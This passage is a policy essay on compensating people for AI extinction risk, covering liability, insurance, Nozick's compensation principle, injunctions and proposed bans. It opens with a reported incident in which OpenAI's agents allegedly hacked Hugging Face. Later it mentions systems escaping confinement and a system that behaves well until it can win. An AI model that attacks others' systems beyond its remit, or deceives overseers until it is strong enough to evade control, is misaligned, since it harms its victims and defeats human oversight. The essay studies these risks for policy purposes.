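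Hugging Face did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. The first lawsuit came on September 29 from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that says it was not a victim. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes its claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." The group sued under California's laws on unfair competition and unauthorized access to computers. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports its allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order against further attacks. OpenAI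 says the suit has no merit.

The victim of this near miss decided that suing was not worth the trouble. When the nonprofit group filed its suit, no court had ordered OpenAI to pay anyone for the attack. OpenAI did change some of its conduct before any court had ruled. It told Playtech's source that it had taken several measures in response, and announced a wider review of how its models act. Embarrassment or fear of new regulation could explain these changes as well as fear of damages could.

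Weil's rules would have given Hugging Face a much better reason to sue. Suppose it could prove a loss of $100 million. If a jury thought that OpenAI's conduct had carried a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction, the expected harm would be $820 million, and plenty of law firms would take such a case for a share of the award. An award of $820 million would be about eight times the compensation, so courts might uphold it under the Supreme Court's limit. If the jury put the chance at 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be $82 billion, or 820 times the compensation, and courts would almost certainly not uphold an award that large. These figures assume that a near miss was certain. If it was not, the correct awards would be larger.

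The two companies might also settle out of court. Suppose the law let Hugging Face keep only a tenth of the $820 million and sent the rest to a safety fund, much as Hanson wants. If Hugging Face won at trial, it would get $182 million, made up of $100 million in compensation and $82 million from the larger award, and OpenAI would pay $920 million. If OpenAI offered $200 million beforehand, Hugging Face would do better by accepting, OpenAI would save $720 million, and the fund would get nothing. Letting victims keep the whole award would remove this incentive to settle at the fund's expense, but it would pay them enormous sums for a danger that everyone else also faced.

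## What insurers will and will not cover

Nozick's worry about forbidding every risk that people could not pay for is less serious when they can buy insurance. Suppose a young driver has $2,000 and could cause a $500,000 injury. A law requiring her to own $500,000 would probably keep her off the road for life, whereas one requiring insurance might cost her $1,000 a year, and her insurer would compensate anyone she hit.

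Weil's insurance requirement would treat AI developers in much the same way. But it works only if insurers refuse projects that are too dangerous and accept the others, and they have no reason to do either when the risk is extinction.

### Why an insurer can cover a house fire

Suppose 10,000 households each face a 1 in 1,000 chance this year of a fire that would do $300,000 of damage. An insurer that covers them all can expect about ten fires and $3 million in claims. It could charge each household $300 for the claims and another $100 for its costs and profit. Some years will have more fires, but a year with twenty or more would come only about once in three centuries, so the insurer can manage with modest reserves.

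A home insurer knows roughly how often houses burn, can measure the damage, and covers many houses that rarely burn at the same time. It would survive a bad year, and its customers would still be alive to file claims.

AI already strains one of these conditions, because many AI failures may happen at once. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. Suppose the 10,000 customers were businesses that all relied on one model, and each year there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault in that model that cost every one of them $300,000. Claims would still average $3 million a year. But the insurer would pay nothing in almost every year and $3 billion in the year of the fault, far more than $4 million a year in premiums could cover.

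An **uninsurable risk** is one that no private insurer can cover, because the loss is too large, too correlated or would destroy the insurer. Human extinction is uninsurable for all three reasons, and nobody would be left to make a claim or pay it. It also fails the other conditions for insurance. An insurer cannot spread the risk because there is only one humanity, cannot estimate the chance because there is no record of past human extinctions, and cannot set a sum that would measure the loss to the people killed.

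After permanent disempowerment, the insurer and its customers might both still exist, but they could enforce a claim only if whoever had taken power allowed it. The gradual version that Kulveit and colleagues describe might not produce a claim at all, since insurers pay for events and no single event would mark the loss. Tran uses Louis Pauly's scheme, which sorts risks by how complex they are and how long they take to unfold. Private insurers do best with simple, quick losses that have identifiable victims. Slow harms to whole societies, such as climate change, already exceed what insurance markets can absorb, and a gradual loss of human control would fall in the same category.

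### Cover that costs nothing

Because cover for extinction would be almost free, a law that required it could push developers in the wrong direction. Suppose the law requires developers to insure against every harm their systems might do, extinction included, and a developer can build a system in two ways:

| Design | Chance of a $1 billion accident | Chance of extinction | Claims the insurer expects to pay | Expected deaths from extinction |
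|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.01% | $10 million | 820,000 |
| B | 0.5% | 0.1% | $5 million | 8.2 million |

Design B would cost half as much to insure, so the law would push the developer towards it even though it is ten times as likely to kill everyone. The insurer would have set the premium correctly, because the premium would reflect exactly what the insurer would have to pay.

A regulator might require insurers to hold enough money to honour their policies. At $1 million per life, covering extinction would take $8.2 quadrillion, which no insurer or government has. Every project would then be illegal, even one with a 1 in a trillion chance of disaster, because the reserve depends on the size of the loss and not on its probability. Without the reserve, the insurance would cost almost nothing. Either way, it would not matter how dangerous insurers think a project is. Soares's scheme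 avoids this by making developers pay the people at risk straight away.

In 2017, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie proposed requiring insurance for dangerous pathogen research. Insurance suits that research better than it suits AI development, because most laboratory accidents would leave the courts open and the insurers in business. If an escaped virus killed 1,000 people, claims at $1 million each would total $1 billion, and premiums for that risk would give a laboratory a reason to choose safer experiments. If the virus killed 100,000, the $100 billion in claims would probably be too much for private insurers. The chance of a pandemic that nobody survived would add nothing to the premium, just as with AI.

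### What insurers sold in 2026

Insurers are still a long way from covering even the smaller disasters. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers cover are "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes them, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. An insurer may therefore have to pay for a chatbot's bad advice without having charged for the risk.

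Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures a member of the public. An article in the National Law Review explains that one form excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. That phrase is broad enough that an insurer may be able to rely on it even if AI was only one cause of the harm. The insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion in several specialist policies, which may apply to claims involving almost any use of AI.

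Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites an unnamed reviewer's count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. An insurer that files an exclusion does not have to include it in a policy. AIG and Chubb, for example, can use Verisk's forms, and AIG's spokesman said the company adopts the standard forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

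A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI, but in small amounts. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. It would pay, for example, when an AI agent exceeds its authority or gives unsafe answers. Bloomberg Law notes that some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude systems the buyer cannot explain.

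The largest developers cannot buy the insurance they need. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that they would pay for billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though the figure is uncertain because it comes from unnamed people cited by the Financial Times. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to cover lawsuits. Anthropic was already using its own funds for part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, Semafor reported. Saving for lawsuits may be prudent, but a company still can't pay more than it owns.

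Anthropic makes the same point about much larger losses in the share prospectus it filed in autumn 2026. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's warning that after a catastrophic AI incident no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company has given indemnities, or promises to cover other people's losses, with no upper limit.

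Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. In it, the company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and run it with enough safeguards, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies list every danger they can think of in these documents, partly so that shareholders cannot complain later. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says that long lists are common. The warning is therefore a legal precaution rather than a forecast. But Anthropic would surely prefer to tell investors that it was fully insured, so its doubts about insurers' capacity are worth taking seriously.

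Many of the people who complain about the shortage of coverage also hope to sell policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry think the warnings are overblown and part of a sales campaign. That sales interest does not change the limit on Munich Re's policy or the wording of Verisk's forms. But neither is evidence about extinction. Insurers are worried about defamation, injuries and bad advice, and would probably have written the same exclusions if nobody had suggested that AI could kill everyone.

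### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because people who know someone else will pay may take less care. Economists call this **moral hazard**. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting their customers, charging careful ones less and refusing to cover the least careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

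Suppose a company with $5 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion accident, and a $60 million safety measure would halve that chance. The measure would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so the company ought to buy it. Without insurance, the company is judgment-proof beyond its $5 billion, so the measure would reduce its expected losses by only $25 million, and the company would not buy it. If the company were fully insured at a premium equal to the expected loss, the measure would cut the premium from $200 million to $100 million, and the company would buy it. But if the insurer charged $200 million whatever the company did, the measure would save the company nothing, and it would have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

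The insurer has to notice whether the company has taken the measure. Someone would also have to make the company buy the insurance, because it would have little reason to spend $200 million to avoid an expected bill of $50 million.

Trout and colleagues describe how insurers facing new fire hazards from electricity founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test equipment. Industrial injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law had clarified who was liable and required employers to insure. Insurers' safety engineers deserve some of the credit, though machines were also getting safer. Trout also lists failures, in which insurers set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*,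 and insurers never developed the means to check their customers' security well enough to improve it.

Trout expects insurers to do the most good where companies face the least pressure from elsewhere to prevent harm. Customers hurt by a company's product will go elsewhere, but bystanders hurt by an accident have no business to withdraw, and managers easily convince themselves that a rare catastrophe will not happen to them. He finds these problems throughout the AI industry, along with a race for market share that favours spending on capabilities over safety. He thinks insurers could do a lot of good there, but that this will not happen by itself, because ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes.

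Trout proposes a law requiring the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, but not routine accidents, and encouraging them to use a single specialist insurer. Rival insurers might compete by asking fewer questions, and a single insurer would not face that pressure. It could overcharge, which is one reason to prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would also bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a captive only moves money around within that company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if AI insurance grows, although it did not pay for the paper.

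Insurers would still have to set a price. They usually rely on past claims, but Trout and colleagues point out that the length of tasks AI agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims involve systems that businesses no longer use. They recommend testing the systems directly, much as companies hire hackers to attack their networks. AI catastrophes have left no claims. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. The resulting prices would be guesses, but insurers would probably think harder about them if they had to defend them to a regulator.

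### Would preventing smaller disasters prevent the largest?

Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that covering risks "correlated with extinction" may help to control that risk. An insurer that paid for break-ins by AI agents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, would want developers to confine their agents properly, which would also make it harder for a much more dangerous system to escape. Insurance would give the insurer a reason to inspect before anything went wrong, whereas punitive damages for near misses depend on somebody being hurt and winning in court.

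This is plausible where one weakness could lead to both a small disaster and a large one. But the insurer will choose measures according to the claims they prevent. Suppose it can require a developer to take one of two measures, each costing $50 million. Stronger confinement would prevent $100 million of expected claims and cut the risk of extinction by a quarter. Research on detecting a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win would cut the risk of extinction by half, but it would prevent only $5 million of expected claims because such a system does no damage until then. The insurer would require the confinement, which is better than nothing, but never the research.

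Insurance may also increase AI development. Trout and colleagues recommend insurance partly because they think it enables new technology. They note that electric utilities would not invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their losses. They also cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted slowing their use of AI for fear of errors. If insurance calmed those fears, businesses would buy more AI and developers would have more money to build it. Suppose insurers' inspections halved the risk of extinction from each project, from 0.2% to 0.1%, but the number of projects rose from 5 to 12. If the risks were independent, the total risk would rise from 1.0% to 1.2%.

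Requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover is less likely to have this effect than cheap cover for the businesses that use their systems, because a developer that had to pay for it might drop its riskiest projects. Trout distinguishes how carefully a company does something from how much of it the company does, and argues that insurers who can improve the level of care will more or less improve the amount of activity too. That is reasonable when the premium reflects the whole danger, but when it leaves out extinction, a company can pay a fair price for everything its insurer covers and still do far too much.

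### Paying for losses too large for insurers

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could just about cover an AI catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger losses, they suggest combining several sources of money, each of which would start to pay when the one before it ran out.

The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. The operator of a reactor buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the reactor operators must contribute, up to a limit, and beyond that the matter goes to Congress. If five AI developers had a similar arrangement, with $10 billion of private insurance each and a duty to contribute up to $20 billion each to any one disaster, up to $110 billion would be available for a disaster. That would cover the $100 billion in direct damage that Trout and colleagues use as an example, but not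 the trillions they fear the economy could lose afterwards if insurers and investors took fright.

The developers' shareholders and customers would pay for most of such a disaster, and taxpayers or the victims for the rest. Each company would have a reason to worry about the others' safety, because it would share the bill. But the contributions would fall due after the disaster, when a panic about AI might have destroyed the value of every company that owed them. Nobody could collect them after extinction. The arrangement also gives little guidance on how much care each company should take. In his earlier paper on government insurance, Trout points out that the American government calculated nuclear operators' fees for its own guarantee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running its plant more carefully.

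*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the leading AI companies, that would enforce safety standards, investigate members' incidents and pool their research. The case for it is that courts are slow and most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers, so nobody finds out what went wrong. Members would judge one another better than most outsiders could, but they might agree on lenient standards that suited them all, and they may not want to show rivals how their systems work. Members would fund every payout, so the mutual could cover no more than they could jointly afford. It would pay nothing after extinction or a permanent loss of control, so people at risk of either would benefit only if members' checks on one another made it less likely.

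Catastrophe bonds use investors' money to cover disasters. For example, investors might put $1 billion into a fund in return for generous interest paid by an AI developer or its insurer. If a disaster described in the contract happens within three years, the fund pays the $1 billion towards the losses. Otherwise, the investors get it back. Because the money is set aside before the disaster, it does not matter whether the company responsible can pay. Such bonds might add a few billion dollars for well-defined events, such as an AI system shutting down a power grid. It would be much harder to write a contract that defined a gradual loss of human control.

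Bond investors would not ask for extra interest to cover the risk of extinction, because they would also lose everything else they owned. The bonds would have the same flaw as Nozick's market in death payments, where the price stays the same however dangerous the system becomes. If an AI system took permanent control, the fund might still hold the money, but it would be useful only if someone were free to spend it.

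The government is usually the insurer of last resort. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and major building projects stalled until the government stepped in. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or to leave victims without help, so taxpayers already carry this risk and the government might as well charge for it. Tran is less sure that public money should back private technology. Many governments compensate the few people injured by vaccines, but vaccination clearly benefits the public, and it is much harder to say that every AI product does.

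Trout wants developers to pay a fee before each training run. To set it, the government would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely it was. To discourage lying, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose the experts predict on average that 20% of their colleagues will put a risk above 1%, and 40% do so. The experts who gave that answer earn a bonus. According to the theory, each expert does best by answering honestly as long as most of the others do.

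This is clever because nobody has to wait for a disaster to find out who was right. But it rewards people for reporting what they believe, even if nearly all the experts share the same mistaken confidence. Developers would also save billions by reporting low risks, far more than any likely bonus, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when the government sets that developer's fee.

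Trout would spend the fees on safety research through Quadratic Financing, in which the government adds more money to projects that attract many contributors. If one developer gave $9 million to a project, the project would get $9 million. If nine developers gave $1 million each, it would get $81 million. This would favour research that the whole industry needs over research that helps one company.

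Trout concedes that governments could not pay after an existential catastrophe either. Unlike the others, though, his scheme has the government collect money for the worst risks before any catastrophe. This works as a tax, which would give developers that paid it a reason to be careful even about extinction. But the people at risk would not receive the money. They would benefit only if the research made them safer, and about 96% of them live outside the United States, even though the US government would decide how to spend the money.

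The fee would also have the same limit as Soares's payments. No company could pay it for a 1% risk of extinction, so the government would have to be ready to stop a developer that went ahead without paying.

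## From impermissible risk to enforced ban

If P1 to P4 are true, a developer acts impermissibly when it imposes a serious risk of extinction and cannot compensate the people it endangers. Under P5, other people may stop it. Nozick accepts something close to P5, because he thinks people may sometimes forbid an act that might harm them. But he also thinks they sometimes have to compensate the person they stop, which might make a ban on AI development very expensive.

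### The epileptic, the gambler and the factory

Nozick considers an epileptic driver who might never hit anyone. In a society that depends on cars, taking away his licence harms him seriously and leaves him paying for taxis. The people who ban him from driving gain the extra safety, so Nozick suggests that they should compensate him for what he loses.

People don't owe compensation to everyone they stop from doing something risky. If a man wants to play Russian roulette on you, you may stop him in self-defence and owe him nothing. If a manufacturer wants to use a cheap process that might harm people near his factory, those people don't have to compensate him for the profits he loses when they stop him.

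Nozick first tries to separate these cases by asking whether almost everyone does the activity and whether it matters in their lives. Driving passes this test, while Russian roulette and the dangerous process fail it. But the result depends on how one describes the act. Roulette is a dangerous way of having fun and the process is a dangerous way of earning a living, and almost everyone does those things. So he considers the effect of the ban instead. Under his **Principle of Compensation**, when a ban on acts that only might harm others disadvantages some people, those it protects must compensate them for that disadvantage.

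A disadvantage, in this sense, leaves someone worse off than people normally are. The manufacturer who loses his most profitable option but has other profitable ones is poorer than he would have been but still in a normal position, so his neighbours owe him nothing. If the process were his only way to earn a living, Nozick thinks they might owe him something.

The payment can be much smaller than full compensation. Suppose the epileptic would have spent $4,000 a year on a car and now spends $7,000 on taxis. The people who stopped him from driving owe him about $3,000 a year, even if he loved driving so much that he would not have given it up for less than $10,000. Handfield discusses a similar case, a person who enjoys hunting down those who wronged her, and infers that Nozick measures disadvantage by an objective standard that ignores unusual tastes.

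The principle also discourages bans that aren't worth having. If 1,000 road users each gained $2 worth of safety from keeping the epileptic off the road, they could raise only $2,000. That is less than they would owe him, so they would have to let him drive.

### What a banned company could claim

A leading AI company most closely resembles the factory. It has a legitimate purpose, makes money in an unusual way, and uses a process that could destroy the neighbourhood. Suppose a ban forced 10,000 researchers out of jobs paying $1 million a year and into jobs paying $300,000. Together they would lose $7 billion a year, but nobody earning $300,000 is worse off than people normally are. The same is true of investors who put their money into something else. On Nozick's principle, the public would probably owe neither group compensation.

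The company might instead ask for a price to stop, as a landowner can ask for a price to sell. Nozick replies that some services are unproductive, such as a gangster's offer not to burn down a shop. Someone who buys bread is better off because the baker exists, but a shopkeeper who pays the gangster is no better off than if the gangster didn't exist. Nozick would let an author who has discovered someone's embarrassing secret charge for leaving it out of her book, but only as much as she would lose in royalties. If she would lose $5,000, she may not ask for $50,000, even if that person would pay it.

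An AI company is partly like a baker, since its customers benefit from its products. But if the world paid it to abandon a dangerous project, the world would be buying relief from a danger the company had created. So the company could not charge what people's safety is worth to them, or the share of that price it might have won by bargaining.

Other people might have better claims to compensation. If a worldwide ban stopped poor countries from building advanced AI while rich countries kept the systems they already had, the poor countries could fall below the normal position. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced a similar problem, and it promises that countries giving up nuclear weapons will have access to civilian nuclear technology. A ban that also withdrew existing systems might disadvantage a blind man who relies on one to read his post. Patients who would have gained from a future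 cure may be badly harmed by the delay, but the principle does not cover them because the ban does not forbid them to do anything.

### Is there a stopping point?

Rothbard, an anarchist libertarian, thought that Nozick's permission to forbid risky acts had no limit. In a chapter republished by Mises Daily as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, he asks why a state with Nozick's powers could not lock up all teenage black males, whom he describes as the group most likely to commit crimes in the United States at the time, and "compensate" them with good food, playgrounds and job training. He adds that such a state could also ban alcohol, which makes crime and road accidents more likely, and hand out free grape juice as compensation.

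The detention example shows that compensation alone cannot justify a restriction, so Nozick would need some further limit to rule out such detention. But detention takes away almost all of a person's freedom because of the group he belongs to, whereas a ban on dangerous AI development would forbid one activity for everyone because of what it might do. A ban on drinking is a closer comparison, since it also forbids an activity. The best reply to that comparison is that one person's drinking exposes any given stranger to a very small risk, and that most societies do forbid the riskier combination of drinking and driving.

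Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, makes the objection more precise by distinguishing between starting to cross someone's boundary and making a crossing more likely. On his view, you may stop an armed robber who is breaking into your house, even if you aren't certain his gun is loaded, but you may not stop a group of known robbers from meeting for pizza. Warren thinks Nozick blurs this distinction, especially by allowing force when nobody knows how great a risk is. Nozick does say that others may stop a person from punishing people by a procedure that "isn't known not to be risky".

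Warren's line is hard to apply to AI, however. He admits in a footnote that it does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, and training a powerful new AI system looks more like a dangerous experiment than a pizza night. He also discusses an exception for imminent catastrophe. If Professor Evil builds a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button, Warren thinks killing the professor to save the world is acceptable.

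AI developers are not trying to destroy anything, so the comparison depends on what "imminent" means. If a harm is imminent only when it is about to happen, a training run that might lead to disaster in five years does not qualify. If a harm is imminent when people are about to lose their last good chance to prevent it, the run might qualify, because a system that has escaped human control may be impossible to stop. The second meaning makes more sense when nobody can repair the damage, but it gives governments much more room to claim an emergency.

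Even if people may forbid some risks, someone needs the authority to forbid them. Nozick holds that an organization has only the rights that individuals transfer to it. If one company's project is dangerous enough that you may stop it in self-defence, your government may stop it on your behalf. If ten projects are each tolerable and dangerous only together, nobody has a right to stop any particular one, so no government can acquire that right. The companies could agree to limit themselves, but each would do best by staying out of the agreement while the others limited themselves.

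Nozick also doesn't think that an outsider who benefits from such an agreement has to join it. In his example, neighbours take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker, and after 138 days your turn comes. You have enjoyed some of the broadcasts, but he thinks you don't have to give up a day. On this view, a pact between AI companies could not bind a rival that never signed it. Anyone who stopped the rival would have to show that the rival's own project was dangerous enough to justify stopping it.

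Borders raise a different problem for P5. Davidson (1977), in *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks why Nozick's protective agency, which grows into a state by shielding its clients from risk, would ever stop at a border, since dangers can come from any distance. A company in California endangers Brazilians and Californians equally, so P5 gives both the same right to stop it. Eight billion people would therefore have that right, and most of them have no means of using it.

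### How the law protects what money cannot replace

Courts already decide when to make people pay for a harm and when to forbid it. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave lawyers their standard account of the choice. The law first decides who has the entitlement, for instance whether a resident is entitled to clean air or a factory is entitled to pollute. Then it decides whether others need the holder's consent or may simply pay. For pollution this gives four possibilities:

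| Who holds the entitlement | Others need the holder's consent | Others may pay instead |
|---|---|---|
| The resident | The factory must stop unless the resident agrees | The factory may pollute if it pays damages |
| The factory | The factory may pollute unless it agrees to stop | The resident may stop the factory by paying for its losses |

Writers on pollution had mostly overlooked the last possibility. It resembles Nozick's Principle of Compensation, though his principle would usually make the resident pay less or nothing.

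According to TOTM's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, an economics blog's summary of the article, a rule that requires consent suits cases where the loss is hard to value beforehand and negotiation is easy. A rule that requires only payment suits the opposite cases. AI development presents both difficulties, since nobody can value the loss of humanity and nobody can negotiate with everyone. The impossibility of payment is the more serious problem, because governments can try to negotiate for their citizens, but a rule that lets developers go ahead and pay gives people no protection if payment is impossible.

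Calabresi and Melamed also use their framework to explain criminal punishment. If a car thief only had to pay the price of the car, he could choose to replace the rule requiring the owner's consent with one requiring only payment. A penalty on top of that price deters this. The same reasoning would support fines or prison for a developer that defied a ban, even if it had offered to pay for any harm it caused.

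They add a third kind of rule, inalienability, which forbids some transfers even when both sides agree. In most countries, for example, a person cannot sell himself into slavery. Nozick would allow that sale, but Rothbard would not, because he thinks no contract can give up a person's control of his own will or his descendants' rights. Rothbard would oppose a ban on merely risky development, but he would also have to say that no payment to people alive today could buy the self-government of those born later.

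A court can also order someone to stop, by issuing an injunction. In American law, a person seeking an injunction usually has to show that the harm would be irreparable, meaning that money could not adequately make up for it. For example, a judge may stop a neighbour from cutting down your 300-year-old oak, because damages would not give you another one. Extinction meets this condition at least as clearly as any other harm.

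But the harm must also be probable enough. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court said that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction is not likely in the ordinary sense, so a court that followed the rule strictly would not block AI development that carried that risk, even though it would block the probable destruction of an oak tree.

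### The lawsuit against the collider

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in an American court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the border between France and Switzerland. They claimed that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or start a reaction that would turn the planet into a strange form of matter. The American government replied with a safety review in which CERN, the European organization that runs the collider, found no basis for concern.

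Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) without deciding whether the collider was safe. The plaintiffs relied on a law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of "major federal actions". The United States had paid $531 million of the collider's $5.84 billion cost, about 9%, and had no vote at CERN. As the ABA Journal reported, the judge thought this contribution too small to count as a major federal action. She also rejected a claim based on the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger, because the European documents the plaintiffs cited were not part of American law.

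Wagner appealed and lost for other reasons. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that he had no right to sue, since "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. It added that even if it were an injury, the American government had not caused it, and an order against the government would not have stopped the collider. CERN was not a party because nobody had properly served it with the lawsuit.

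A lawsuit against an American AI company would avoid some of these obstacles, because a court could order the company itself to stop. The company might also have a weaker claim that the danger was speculative, since many AI researchers take the danger from future AI seriously and some developers publicly warn about it, whereas CERN's experts saw no reason to worry. However, a company that trains a model with its own money is not carrying out a federal action, so the environmental law would not help. Federal courts are also reluctant to hear complaints that everyone shares equally. This makes sense for a grievance about government spending but works badly for extinction, which would injure everyone in the same way.

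### A duty to regulate

Under P5, governments may act. The legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires them to. They think the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, and that it covers dangers to human existence as well as to the environment. Human rights law also requires states to protect life. They conclude that together these rules oblige states to reduce the danger of extinction from AI, even though nobody knows how large that danger is.

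They find that existing rules fall short. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to shut down certain systems safely, but neither it nor the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI directly addresses extinction.

Their argument would answer the objection that a right to stop developers leaves governments free to do nothing. But it depends on a disputed principle, and they admit that its exact legal content is still under debate. The Hawaii court's ruling also shows that such a principle may be of little help to a citizen in a national court. The United States has long maintained that its main human rights treaty protects only people on US territory and under its jurisdiction, which would exclude most of the people American developers endanger. A government might also meet a duty to reduce a danger through inspections and safety standards, without banning its source.

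### Four kinds of ban

People who call for a ban on AI development may mean very different things. The argument from uncompensable harm supports banning a project only while the project imposes a large risk and the people at risk have not received compensation.

| Kind of ban | When it ends | Does the argument support it? |
|---|---|---|
| On all frontier development | Only if governments repeal it | No, since it also stops projects that are safe enough |
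| Above a capability level | When governments raise the level | Only as a rough guide to which projects are dangerous |
| Until developers show that a project is safe | When the risk is low enough | Yes |
| Until developers pay those at risk or buy cover | When they have paid or bought it | Yes for payment, but not for insurance |

A ban on all frontier development goes too far because "frontier" only means the most advanced work at a given time. The best chess program was once at the frontier, and it endangered nobody. Someone could still defend a total ban by arguing that nobody can tell safe projects from dangerous ones, but this is a claim about how hard it is to show that a project is safe.

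A limit on capability is easier to defend as a practical rule. Suppose regulators forbid systems above a certain level because half of the projects there are dangerous. The developers of the other half are in the position of the harmless epileptic. The law already accepts this sort of unfairness in drink-driving rules, since a driver slightly over the alcohol limit may be able to get home safely, but the police can't test everyone's driving individually. The limit still has to follow the danger reasonably closely, and regulators have to move it as they learn more.

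A ban that lasts until a developer has shown its project to be safe fits the argument better, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Nozick does on people with untested methods of punishment. However, developers may have to build a system to find out how it behaves, and no test available today could show that the chance of extinction is below 1 in 10 million. A condition that nobody can meet is a total ban in practice, and its supporters should say so. A more workable rule might let developers go ahead in stages, with outsiders checking each system before anyone builds a larger one.

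P1 most directly supports a ban that ends once the developer has paid for the risk. But a developer with $70 billion could afford to compensate everyone for a risk of at most about 1 in 117,000, so a more dangerous project would remain illegal until its developer made it safer. Insurance should not end the ban, because extinction cover costs almost nothing and would pay nobody. The argument therefore supports a rule that lets a developer proceed if it has either shown that the risk is very small or paid everyone for the risk that remains.

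### What people have proposed

The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

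The demand for scientific agreement is a version of the ban that lasts until safety is shown. The demand for public support is closer to requiring consent, which P1 does not do. But it would let a majority accept a risk for a minority that refused it, so someone who thinks only consent can justify such a risk should find it too weak. The statement has no legal force, and no government had adopted its terms by early October 2026.

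In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would limit AI capability by restricting computing power. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 calculations and monitor any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about twenty times as many calculations as the limit would allow. The draft would therefore forbid training new systems on the scale of GPT-4, which millions of people have used without any catastrophe.

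The treaty sets the limit so low because training methods improve. A run of a given size produces a more capable system each year, so a limit that looks strict today may be loose in five years. But this is a prediction about future methods, and a developer who could show that a particular run was safe would have a fair complaint. No state had signed the treaty by early October 2026.

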